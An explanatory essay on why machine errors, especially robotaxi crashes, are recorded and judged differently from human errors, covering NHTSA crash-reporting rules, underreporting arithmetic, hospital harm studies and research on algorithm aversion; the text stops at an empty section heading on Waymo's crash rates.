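# Unequal scrutiny of AI and human errors, and which AI failures it misses

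## What does it mean to scrutinize machine errors more than human ones?

Software and people both make mistakes when they drive taxis, grade essays, read medical scans and write code, but their mistakes do not get equal scrutiny. Scrutiny is the effort people put into noticing, investigating and penalizing an error. Some machine errors, above all crashes of self-driving cars, get far more reporting and investigation than the same errors by people. Others, such as a wrong grade from a grading program, can get less. Scrutiny matters for safety because most of what we know about how often people and machines fail comes from records, and a record exists only if somebody looked, worked out what had happened and wrote it down.

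Suppose that a robotaxi, a driverless taxi, rolls into the car ahead at a red light in San Francisco, doing $600 of damage and hurting nobody. The San Francisco Police Department's *Vehicle Crashes* order requires officers to fill out a state collision form for every autonomous vehicle crash, with or without injury. The company must also report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) exempts some crashes with damage under $1,000, but not those in which the automated car struck something. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that each report takes about two hours of work, half by an engineer and the rest by two managers and a lawyer. NHTSA publishes the report after removing personal details and claimed trade secrets.

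In the other version, a person is driving. Under the same police order, officers need not investigate or report the crash, and NHTSA does not require individual motorists to report it. The two drivers may swap insurance details, or one may give the other some cash. In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019*, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) estimated that about 60% of US crashes that damage only property are never reported to the police. A year later, anyone can download a record of the robotaxi's crash, but any record of the human driver's crash is probably in an insurer's files.

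### Three stages that can come apart

Scrutiny of an error has three stages: noticing that it occurred, investigating what caused it and whose error it was, and penalizing the responsible party, whether through a fine, a lawsuit, a suspended permit or lost customers. An error can receive a lot of scrutiny at one stage and little at another, so a claim that machines get "more scrutiny" is incomplete unless the stage is specified.

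Robotaxis in San Francisco were for some time a clear example. In a June directive, the San Francisco Police Department (2023) ordered officers to document every robotaxi collision but told them not to cite a robotaxi that had broken down in the road. Under separate department guidelines, an officer who saw a robotaxi commit a moving violation could stop the car and had to write an incident report, but could not issue a ticket if the driver's seat was empty. The police were thus set up to notice almost every error but had no penalty to impose. A person who made the same illegal turn could have been fined, but nobody would have investigated how they had learned to drive. California has since narrowed the gap in penalties. In April 2026, the state announced rules that let police cite the company for a moving violation (Rodriguez, *Driverless cars can now get citations*, 2026).

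Errors are also investigated unequally, because "human error" can serve as a final answer in a way that "machine error" rarely does. *Human error is ok, machine madness is a no no. Why?* (2026), by the technology writer Malik, looked at three recent technology failures, including the AI company Anthropic's release of 512,000 lines of its own internal code to a public software registry. All three were attributed to human error, and people seemed able to accept them. "We forgive human error as if it were weather," Malik wrote. That is a columnist's impression, and specialists in how complex systems fail disputed it. In a comment on Malik's follow-up, *What's wrong in my thinking about Errors?* (2026), a reader who had investigated mining incidents objected that investigators there could not stop at "human error" while anyone could still ask why the person had erred. Both observations can hold,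 because industries with professional investigators look for the causes of a human error, while in much of ordinary life people stop asking once an error is called human.

### From true errors to recorded ones

A simple formula connects what happens with what the records show:

recorded errors = true errors × chance noticed × chance attributed to the right source × chance reported

Each chance applies only to the errors that passed the previous step. An error must be noticed before it can be attributed, and even a correctly attributed error leaves no record if the person who noticed it doesn't report it. Multiplying the three chances therefore gives the overall recording rate.

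Suppose people make 1,000 errors at a job, and a machine makes 200 doing the same amount of the same work. If 10% of the human errors and 90% of the machine errors are recorded, the records will show 100 human errors and 180 machine errors. The machine will look almost twice as error-prone as people, even though it made one-fifth as many errors. The table gives one set of chances that would produce these recording rates, along with a third case in which nobody watches the machine closely.

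| Case | True errors | Noticed | Attributed correctly | Reported | Records under the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 50% | 80% | 25% | 100 |
| Closely watched machine | 200 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 180 |
| Unwatched machine | 200 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 10 |

The ranking reverses whenever the ratio of the two recording rates exceeds the ratio of the true errors. In the first two rows, the machine's recording rate is nine times the human one, but people make only five times as many errors, so the machine looks worse. If the human recording rate rose from 10% to 18%, each would have 180 recorded errors.

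The same calculation can be done with real figures. If police learn of only 40% of the property-damage crashes that people cause, and a robotaxi company reports all of its own, then a fleet that crashes as often as human drivers will appear to crash two and a half times as often. Blincoe and colleagues estimated that 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported, which gives a factor of about one and a half. They believe that virtually all deaths and critical injuries reach the police, so the distortion nearly disappears for the gravest crashes. Comparisons of people and machines are therefore more trustworthy for more severe crashes.

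In the third row, the records are instead distorted in the machine's favor. The unwatched machine makes 200 errors and people notice 100 of them, but they trace only 20 to the machine and blame the other 80 on a person. Half of each group gets reported, so the machine's column gains 10 records and the human column wrongly gains 40, for a total of 140. People make five times as many errors as this machine but have fourteen times as many on record. Each misattributed error that gets reported distorts the comparison twice, because it is left out of the machine's count and added to the human one.

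People have been blamed for software errors before. In the British Post Office scandal, which McCarty (2024), in *the infallible computer*, urged scholars who work with computers to consider, an accounting system called Horizon showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office pursued the people who ran its branches for the missing money, and courts convicted hundreds of them. The discrepancies were diligently noticed and reported, but they were attributed to people instead of the software. Horizon was conventional software, but the same thing can happen with AI, quietly and on a small scale. If a clerk copies a chatbot's wrong figure into a letter and signs it, whoever catches the mistake corrects the clerk.

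### Why machines leave more evidence

A robotaxi's high recording rate is due partly to the law and largely to the car's equipment. Automated driving systems carry multiple sensors and cameras and transmit data to their operators, so NHTSA expects companies to be able to report their crashes in detail. The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* regulations define a dedicated recorder that stores the status of the car's sensors for the 30 seconds before a collision. A human driver has no equivalent recorder, so the driver may be the only one who knows whether they glanced at a phone in those 30 seconds, and they have reasons not to mention it.

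Thousands of cars can also run the same software, so engineers can replay a crash on another copy to see whether the fault recurs. If it does, they have learned something about the whole fleet, whereas one driver's lapse at a red light reveals little about the next driver. A single fault that appears in every copy of a system at once is called a correlated failure, and the possibility of one gives investigators a reason to examine a robotaxi's minor crash more closely than a person's.

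When a machine makes an error, investigators can also find the company behind it. NHTSA's order names 106 companies, each with a known address and a legal department, whereas drivers number in the hundreds of millions. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2026) counted more than 900,000 police-reported crashes in 2023, 15% of the total, in which a driver left the scene. These crashes still enter the statistics as human ones, so they do not distort a comparison between people and machines. But if investigators cannot find the driver, they cannot establish why the crash happened, and nobody is penalized.

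These advantages apply to machines that record what they do and that outsiders can identify. A language model's errors may be logged as completely as a robotaxi's, but only its developer can read the logs. Whether anyone notices an error therefore depends on whether the developer is willing to look.

### How much human error hospitals miss

Some of the best measurements of a human recording rate come from hospitals, because outsiders have independently counted the true events there. The internal watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services, its Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG), sampled hospital patients on Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for people over 65. Reviewers identified the patients who had been harmed by their care, and HHS OIG then asked the hospitals what they had on file.

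The first of these studies, HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, examined patients who left hospital in October 2008. Administrators said they relied heavily on incident reporting systems to find problems, but these systems had captured an estimated 14% of the harm. Staff had not perceived another 61% of the events as reportable, and they had not reported the remaining 25% even though they commonly reported events of that kind. Most of the unreported harm was therefore missed before anyone had to decide whether to admit to it.

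A later study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, followed up patients discharged in October 2018. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals answered questions about 266 harm events. They had missed 49% of them and captured 94 (35%), and the inspectors could not tell for the rest. The later study also counted other means of detection, so the rise from 14% may not be as large an improvement as it looks. Reviews of medical records had flagged 54% of the captured events, and systems that monitor patients in real time had flagged 40%. Human error is easier to see where there are instruments to record it, which suggests that part of the gap in scrutiny between people and machines comes from differences in recording equipment.

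Hospitals often did not investigate or report the events they captured. Fierce Healthcare reports that hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 captured events with enough information to judge, and 11 of those investigations led to changes. Rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events to federal or state authorities, but they reported five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*. Hospitals were also no more likely to capture serious harm than temporary harm, unlike the pattern on the roads.

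Some of these patients were harmed by known complications of careful treatment rather than by error. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* reports that 43% of the harm events were preventable. Staff had not regarded 46% of the missed events as harm, and described them as known complications or side effects. Even so, the 14% figure shows how misleading a naive comparison could be. If a medical AI caused harm as often as the staff and its logs captured all of it, those logs would show about seven times as many harmful events as the staff's incident reports.

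### Baselines, biases and near misses

Judging whether a machine is better or worse than people requires a human baseline, which is the rate at which people make the same error under comparable conditions and counting rules. Comparisons most often neglect the counting rules. NHTSA warns that its crash reports are not designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and it does not collect the total miles each fleet drives, which are needed to turn a crash count into a rate.

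What counts as an event also needs to be defined in advance. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as a robotaxi braking just short of a cyclist. Near misses can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone, but they leave no damage for an outsider to find. NHTSA does not require companies to report near misses, reasoning that this would add to their burden.

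Algorithm aversion and automation bias affect scrutiny in opposite ways. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgment over an algorithm's when the algorithm performs as well or better, and it often begins after people see the algorithm err. It mainly affects how harshly people penalize errors, since it depends on a visible mistake. Automation bias occurs when people accept a machine's wrong output, or fail to catch what it missed, because they rely on it. This makes them less likely to notice errors. One person can show both biases, trusting a tool for months without checking it and then abandoning it after a single conspicuous failure.

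Unequal scrutiny may be justified, since a fault that may be in ten thousand cars arguably deserves a closer look than one driver's lapse. But it leaves open which errors the records miss, whether those errors are harmless, and whether scrutiny changes the records it depends on. A company that expects a fine or a week of bad headlines for each report has a reason to look less hard for errors or to report them less often. If the 180 recorded machine errors in the example fell to 90, the count alone would not show whether the machine had become twice as safe or was still making 200 errors, with its recording rate down from 90% to 45%.

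## Do people judge a machine's mistake more harshly than a person's?

A company has more reason to hide its software's errors if people react to them more strongly than to the same errors by a person. In experiments, people often react more strongly to a machine's errors, particularly after they have watched it fail or when it has hurt somebody by accident. But this difference is not universal, and it is fairly small on average. Before anything has gone wrong, people readily take advice from algorithms, and they may blame a company less for harm caused by its software than for harm caused by an employee. Many of these results are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a preference for relying on humans from a reaction to an error.

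### Watching a forecasting model fail

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). *Algorithm Aversion* reports five studies in which people bet money on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They used real data on past applicants, such as test scores and interview quality, to predict how well each had done relative to their classmates. The researchers had built a model from the same data.

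They randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each how the applicant had really done. Another saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, a third saw both sets of forecasts, and a control group saw none. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

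Betting on the model would have earned participants an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for betting on their own forecasts. Yet people who had seen the model's forecasts were much less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same thing happened when participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers, even though the model's advantage was larger on that task. People's errors there were 90–97% larger than the model's, compared with 15–29% larger on the admissions task. Across the five studies, the 741 people who watched both forecasters were among the least likely to bet on the model, although 610 of them had seen it do better.

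Participants had expected too much of the model. In the larger of two airline studies, those who had seen no forecasts thought it would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. Disappointment does not fully explain the results, though. Among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 63% of those who had not seen it forecast bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Participants also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes, so they may have thought a human forecaster was less likely to repeat an error.

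Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. The confidence ratings in their studies support this unevenly. The table gives average confidence in each forecaster on a five-point scale, first among people who had seen no forecasts and then among people who had seen only that forecaster's.

| Task | Human forecaster | Model: unseen → seen | Human: unseen → seen |
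|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | The participant | 3.04 → 2.49 | 2.70 → 2.47 |
| Airlines (410 people) | The participant | 3.40 → 3.34 | 2.85 → 2.90 |
| Airlines (1,036 people) | The participant | 3.75 → 3.34 | 2.92 → 2.78 |
| Admissions | A stranger | 3.30 → 2.86 | 3.11 → 2.79 |

In the first row, participants lost more than twice as much confidence in the model as in themselves. When the human was a stranger, confidence fell by 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the stranger, and with about 90 people in each group that difference could easily be chance. People may therefore seem harsh toward machines partly because they are lenient toward themselves. The last row is the most relevant to unequal scrutiny, because regulators, reporters and passengers mostly judge other people's mistakes.

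That row still shows some asymmetry. The stranger made larger errors than the model, so a similar loss of confidence is a harsher response to the model. Seeing a human err also did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human, even when the human was a stranger.

### The same advice under two labels

A few years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, reported what looks like the opposite result. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed someone's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. (The true weight was 164.) Some participants read that the advice was the average guess of other people, and the rest read that an algorithm had calculated it. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm simply averaged earlier guesses. The researchers then measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

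weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

Someone who guesses 143 pounds, receives advice of 163 and then guesses 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, giving it a weight of 0.45. That was the average weight participants gave to advice from an algorithm, compared with 0.30 for the same advice from people, which is equivalent to a second guess of 149. The difference between the two averages was 0.42 standard deviations (d = 0.42). Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

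People also gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to human advice when predicting the rank of pop songs, and even when guessing whom a stranger would find attractive. Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through a mailing list for specialists in judgment and decision making, to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, they wrongly expected participants to favor the human advice, which suggests that researchers overestimated how common algorithm aversion was.

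The two sets of experiments are compatible, because Logg and colleagues tested people who had not seen the algorithm err. In one experiment they reused the airline task from *Algorithm Aversion* but gave no information about past performance. Of the participants who could bet on the model or on another participant, 88% chose the model, as did 66% of those who could bet on the model or on their own forecast. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups had likewise preferred the model or been indifferent. People seem to start with high expectations of a machine and lower them once they see it make mistakes.

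Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use an algorithm when they don't see its errors, or don't see the algorithm itself, as is often the case for patients in a doctor's office. If so, developers have an awkward incentive, because they can protect users' trust by letting them see fewer errors as well as by reducing the number of errors.

### What hundreds of experiments add up to

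Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, appeared in 2025. In one, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues combined 442 effect sizes from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They proposed that people prefer AI to a human only if they think the AI is more capable and the task does not need personal treatment. Predicting a product's sales meets both conditions, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Diagnosing skin cancer does not meet the second, because patients want a doctor to treat them as individuals even where AI does at least as well.

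People preferred AI where both conditions held (d = 0.27) and preferred humans otherwise (d = −0.50). If ratings follow a bell curve, a d of −0.50 means that a randomly chosen rating of the AI would be lower than a randomly chosen rating of the human about 64% of the time. Coders, rather than the original participants, judged how capable AI seemed and how much personalization each context needed, so the theory depends on the coders seeing these tasks roughly as participants did.

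Preferring a human may be rational in these studies. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) points out that researchers use "algorithm aversion" when the algorithm is better, when nobody knows which is better, and when people are better. The preference is clearly a mistake only in the first case. The −0.50 includes many contexts in which the coders thought people considered AI less capable, and someone who believes that has a sensible reason to choose a human.

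*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants on consumers' responses to AI, including their feelings, behavior and judgments of its competence. The average effect was d = −0.21, which means that a random rating of the AI would be lower than a random rating of a person about 56% of the time.

The gap between −0.50 and −0.21 comes mostly from how the researchers grouped the studies. Qin and colleagues' −0.50 leaves out the contexts in which people preferred AI, whereas Zehnle and colleagues averaged everything. The supplement to Qin and colleagues' *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives separate results for four combinations of capability and personalization. Weighting these by their number of effects gives a rough overall average between −0.2 and −0.3, depending on where the boundaries lie and whether outliers count,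 which is closer to Zehnle and colleagues' figure.

Neither average is a good forecast for a particular situation. According to Zehnle and colleagues' results tables, a new study's effect could plausibly fall between −1.20 and 0.78, which includes both strong aversion and strong appreciation. The table shows some of the variation.

| Comparison | Average d | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Transportation | −0.80 | 7 |
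| Legal and public safety | −0.45 | 28 |
| Social welfare | −0.40 | 15 |
| Operations and management | −0.12 | 167 |
| AI performs worse than the human | −0.53 | 28 |
| AI performs equally well | −0.23 | 102 |
| AI performs better | −0.11 | 35 |
| The human is an expert | −0.27 | 355 |
| The human is not an expert | 0.01 | 83 |
| Each person judges only AI or only a human | −0.19 | 393 |
| Each person judges both | −0.38 | 47 |
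| Studies from 2015–2019 | −0.42 | 97 |
| Studies from 2020 onward | −0.12 | 300 |

The rows on performance come closest to algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Aversion was small when the AI performed as well as the human, and when the AI performed better, the average was indistinguishable from zero. Most of the effects came from studies that gave participants no information about relative performance.

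People's preferences also depend on which human the AI is compared with. They preferred experts to AI but were indifferent between AI and non-experts. This may help explain why Logg and colleagues, whose human advisers were mostly members of the public, found so much appreciation for AI. Both teams found that people were more favorable to AI when each participant judged either the AI or the human, not both. Newspaper readers are usually in that position when they learn about a robotaxi crash, since they don't see a comparable human crash alongside it.

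The large figure for transportation seems to fit the scrutiny of robotaxis, but it rests on only seven effects, and its margin of error runs from almost zero to about twice the estimate. The two teams also disagree about physical machines. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to AI that researchers called a robot (−0.83, from 13 effects), whereas Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger for tangible robots than for intangible algorithms. Until someone explains this conflict, it would be rash to attribute the attention on robotaxis to a dislike of physical machines.

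Aversion to AI seems to be fading. In the most recent studies, people judged AI to be about as competent as humans, although their feelings and behavior still leaned toward humans. But the newest studies in the sample date from 2023, so they are weak evidence about people who have since used chatbots every day.

### Reacting to the error itself

A person can prefer a human doctor without being angrier at a computer's misdiagnosis than at a doctor's, and neither meta-analysis isolates the reaction to an error. Sunstein and Gaffe use the term "asymmetrical forgiveness" for a stronger reaction to an algorithm's error than to a human's. They list it as one of five mechanisms behind algorithm aversion, which also include a desire for control and a belief that human experts have unique knowledge.

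Testing whether people judge a machine's mistake more harshly than a person's requires comparing how much trust each loses, as well as how much each has left. When Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to judge a model and a stranger, those who had seen no forecasts rated the model 0.19 points higher. Among those who had seen errors, the model was still 0.07 points ahead. A survey taken only after the errors would have found no aversion to the model, even though confidence in it had fallen more than confidence in the stranger. A machine can also end up less trusted than a person without having lost more trust, since people who distrusted it from the start may have had little trust to lose.

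*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) studied third parties, who learn of an error without having competed against the algorithm. This removes the self-protection that complicates the forecasting studies. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (Protte and Mir Djawadi, 2025), in a review of earlier work, summarizes the finding as people losing trust in algorithms more quickly after an error, whatever its context or severity. If that holds generally, even a trivial error damages trust in a machine more than trust in a person.

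People also seem to judge humans and machines by different moral criteria. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, the researcher César Hidalgo described dozens of experiments in which thousands of Americans judged short scenarios. Each scenario had a human version and a machine version, with the same action and the same result. In one scenario, an excavator accidentally digs up a grave, and in another, a tsunami alert system fails to warn a coastal town.

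Participants rated how harmful, how intentional and how morally wrong each action was. Hidalgo's team then modeled the ratings of wrongness and found roughly this pattern:

- For a person, wrongness rises with harm × intention.
- For a machine, wrongness rises with harm alone.

In an accident, perceived intention is close to zero, so the product of intention and harm stays low for a person however bad the harm, while a machine's rating keeps rising with the damage. Participants were indeed less forgiving of machines in accidents, especially when someone was physically hurt. The difference shrinks when the harm is slight or when the person seems to have intended it, which is why Hidalgo rejects the idea that people simply favor other humans.

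This pattern would predict much of the unequal scrutiny of AI. A robotaxi that injures a pedestrian causes serious, unintended harm, and in such cases the gap between how harshly people judge machines and humans would be largest. A grading program that gives an essay a C instead of a B does little visible harm, so people would condemn it only slightly more than a human grader. But the prediction covers only errors people know about, and the student may never find out that the grade was wrong.

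People also draw wider conclusions from a machine's failure. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 preregistered studies, with 3,724 participants, on failures in government services such as the allocation of benefits. Participants generalized from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than from one official's failure to other officials. The paper attributes this to people seeing AI systems as an outgroup whose members are all much alike, while seeing humans as individuals.

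Suppose an AI program that manages benefits in one state wrongly cuts off a family's payments. Residents of other states might then doubt their own state's program, even if a different company built it from different data. If a caseworker had made the same mistake, they would be less likely to doubt their own caseworkers. Generalizing makes sense if the two programs share code and could fail together, but both being called AI is weak evidence that they share code. Because distrust spreads, one developer's public failure can also damage its competitors, which gives the whole industry an interest in keeping failures quiet or preventing them.

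Not all studies find that people judge a machine's mistake more harshly. In *When Algorithms Fail*, Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi (2021) found that consumers respond less negatively to a brand when an algorithm's error caused the harm than when a human's did. Drawing on theories about when people perceive something as having a mind, they argue that consumers see an algorithm as less responsible for what it does and therefore blame the company that uses it less.

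This result is compatible with the others because people are judging different things. They can lose trust in a tool, consider its action wrong, and still be relatively lenient with the firm behind it. This matters for scrutiny because the firm, unlike the machine, can be fined, sued or abandoned by its customers. A harsh view of the machine leads to a penalty only if people connect the machine to someone who can be penalized.

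### From survey answers to institutions

Evidence that lay people react more strongly to machine errors does not show that this reaction causes the unequal scrutiny in official records, because several other things would also have to be true.

The experimental findings apply to real situations only if people behave roughly the same way in both, which Sunstein and Gaffe list as an open question. In Zehnle and colleagues' sample, only 5% of effects came from field settings and 12% from studies that gave participants a real incentive. Zehnle and colleagues report that aversion shrinks as studies become more realistic, but the individual comparisons are inconclusive. The average effect was −0.16 with real incentives and −0.22 without, but −0.25 in the field and −0.21 elsewhere, and neither difference was statistically significant. People's reactions can also be changed. *Interaction Context is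 Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found an average reduction of 0.23. That is about the size of Zehnle and colleagues' average effect, though the two figures come from different kinds of study. Telling people how many others had found an algorithm useful was among the more promising approaches.

People also have to learn of an error before they can judge it. Experimenters tell every participant what went wrong and who or what did it, so these studies skip the stages at which most errors drop out of the record. They can help explain why a known robotaxi crash leads to outrage, but not why the crash became known, which sensors and mandatory reporting explain better than psychology does.

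Lay reactions would then need a route into the institution, and that differs between newsrooms, courts and regulators:

- **News coverage.** Editors choose stories partly by guessing what will interest readers. Moral condemnation could make a crash more newsworthy, but so could novelty, and rating an act as wrong is not the same as wanting to read about it. If novelty is the main cause, coverage per crash should fall as robotaxis become familiar, even if people continue to judge them by outcomes.
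- **Courts.** Jurors are the closest match to experimental participants, since they are lay people who judge a single case in detail. But they also hear opposing lawyers, follow instructions on the law and have to agree with one another. Most disputes settle before a jury hears them, so the reaction would matter mainly through lawyers' expectations of what a jury would do.
- **Regulators.** Agency staff are specialists who work under statutes. Public anger can reach them through elected politicians, and Sunstein and Gaffe warn that agencies adopting algorithms may meet serious public resistance. However, a regulator also has reasons to examine robotaxis closely that require no aversion, such as the risk of a correlated failure.

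Specialists may also react differently from the public. Logg and colleagues repeated their advice experiment with 70 people who worked in US national security. These experts gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and did not share the public's preference for the algorithm, so their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people given the same algorithmic advice. Protte and Mir Djawadi cite this study and another in reporting that algorithm aversion is often stronger among experts in a field. Surveys of the public may therefore be a poor guide to how a specialist agency will react.

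Basing policy directly on lay preferences would not always lead to more scrutiny of algorithms. In *Worse Than Human?*, Bambauer and Risch (2022) found that people often preferred to let an algorithm decide, especially when it offered them some benefit over a human. Costs and benefits influenced their choices even more than relative accuracy did. Bambauer and Risch argue that regulators should give these preferences more weight, which would often make it easier to use algorithms.

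Institutions can also add their own bias. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) distinguish individual perceptions of machines from the rules and incentives of organizations. They observe that a machine's output can gain authority because an organization has delegated a task to the machine. In the Horizon scandal, the Post Office and the courts believed the accounting software over the branch managers who disputed it. If public distrust of erring machines had guided these institutions, they would have investigated the software first.

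The most direct test would compare how the same institution treats matched errors by people and machines. Researchers could ask mock juries to award damages for identical crashes, or count news articles per crash after matching for injury, location and novelty. If mach.errors still drew larger awards or more coverage, that would be much better evidence that lay reactions shape institutions than another survey showing that individuals are less forgiving of machines.

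## How do regulators and the public respond when a self-driving car crashes?

Robotaxis and human drivers use the same streets and hit the same things, so their crashes allow a nearly matched comparison of machine and human errors. Regulators treat the two unequally, requiring companies to report robotaxi crashes that two human drivers would settle between themselves. The public's response is less clear. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether people blame the machine or the human more, and fear of self-driving cars rose after a pedestrian's death in 2018 but has since receded.

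### The federal reporting order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 and has amended it three times. The latest amendment took effect on June 16, 2025. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, as in a robotaxi. It also covers Level 2 driver assistance, such as Ford's BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed but needs an attentive human driver. A crash falls under the order if the system was in use at any time within 30 seconds of it, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The table shows the current reporting thresholds.

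| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or the crash involved hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Only property damage, and it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated car did the striking | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
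| Any other property damage | No report | No report |

Before the amendment, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they had to report every crash of an automated car, however minor. Even scraping the undercarriage while turning into a parking lot counted as a crash, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the agency relaxed the one-day deadline partly because its staff often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly about noteworthy crashes.

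Federal agencies need approval from the White House budget office to collect information like this, and in 2026 NHTSA asked to continue for another three years. It expects companies to report about 5,400 crashes of automated vehicles and 3,700 crashes involving Level 2 systems each year. Reporting should take companies about 19,200 hours, down from 31,300 under the previous version, and cost roughly $2.4 million. A NHTSA analyst spends about 15 minutes on most reports. For comparison, Blincoe and colleagues estimated that the United States had 14.2 million crashes in 2019.

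NHTSA received 14 comments on the renewal. Most supported it but asked for changes, and NHTSA decided to leave the order unchanged. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the manufacturers of most vehicles sold in the country, objected to continuing the order in its current form. It argued that NHTSA had underestimated the burden, because a carmaker must review every crash it hears about to find the few it has to report. Manufacturers had submitted about 18,000 claims and notices a year under a separate rule on defects. Level 2 steering assistance was available in roughly half of new vehicles by model year 2025. The Alliance wanted NHTSA to drop Level 2 reporting altogether, exclude minor property damage and shorten the 30-second window to five seconds.

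Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products, supported the extension but thought companies could still withhold too much. Companies can ask NHTSA to keep the written account of a crash confidential, as Tesla has routinely done. They also don't have to report a crash unless they have "notice" of it, and a carmaker that doesn't collect crash data from its vehicles may never receive that notice. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving BlueCruise from a social media post two weeks later, and of another when federal investigators called a month later. Ford had been receiving data from its cars to evaluate the system, but had not set up that program to transmit crash information. Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to detect crashes if they are technically able to.

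The Ford crashes are a strong argument against dropping Level 2 reports, because they killed people and the manufacturer did not know about them, though the Alliance has a reasonable point about paperwork. NHTSA warns that a company with good telemetry may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to complain. The order can therefore make the company that monitors its cars more closely look worse, and neither the 2025 amendment nor the 2026 renewal fixed that.

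### Putting human crashes on the same scale

Data on human drivers' crashes is incomplete, and estimates of how many go unreported vary. Blincoe and colleagues estimate that 60% of property-damage crashes are unreported. NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, completed in 2010, found that about 30% of all crashes went unreported, and a similar survey in 1981 found 47%. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, attributes both 60% and 69.7% to Blincoe and colleagues in different parts of its safety page.

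The choice matters because a fleet that reports everything will appear worse than equally safe human drivers by this factor:

apparent excess = 1 ÷ (1 − share of human crashes unreported)

The 60% estimate gives the factor of 2.5 from the earlier example, while 30% would give 1.4 and 69.7% would give 3.3. But most of the crashes that police don't know about cost little. Blincoe and colleagues attribute 81% of the economic cost of crashes to those that police do know about.

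Many robotaxi reports describe minor collisions. In 41% of the collisions Waymo has reported under the order, no vehicle's speed changed by as much as one mile per hour. The $1,000 damage threshold excludes fewer of these than might be expected, because even a light bump can damage an expensive sensor, according to IIHS.

Another mistake is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles, so its rate should be compared with the second one. Waymo calculates that US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles in 2022, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a fleet with the lower number makes the fleet look about three-quarters worse than it should.

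Several of these problems affect two rates given in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026): 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, based on a public database of AI incidents, and about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The database includes near misses and software anomalies. The incidents came from several places, while the autonomous miles came only from California. The human figure counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles. All three mismatches make self-driving cars look worse by comparison, so the similar rates are not evidence that they crash about as often as people.

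Tow records can make robotaxi crashes look more serious than they are. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined 2,450 automated-vehicle crashes from the federal files. Only the automated car was towed in 791 of them, while the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Fleets send a tow truck for any car that cannot resume driving itself, whatever its condition. If a tow of either vehicle marks a crash as serious, backing collisions seem to make up ten times as large a share of serious crashes for robotaxis as for human drivers. If only tows of the other vehicle count, no backing collisions qualify as serious.

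### How often Waymo crashes

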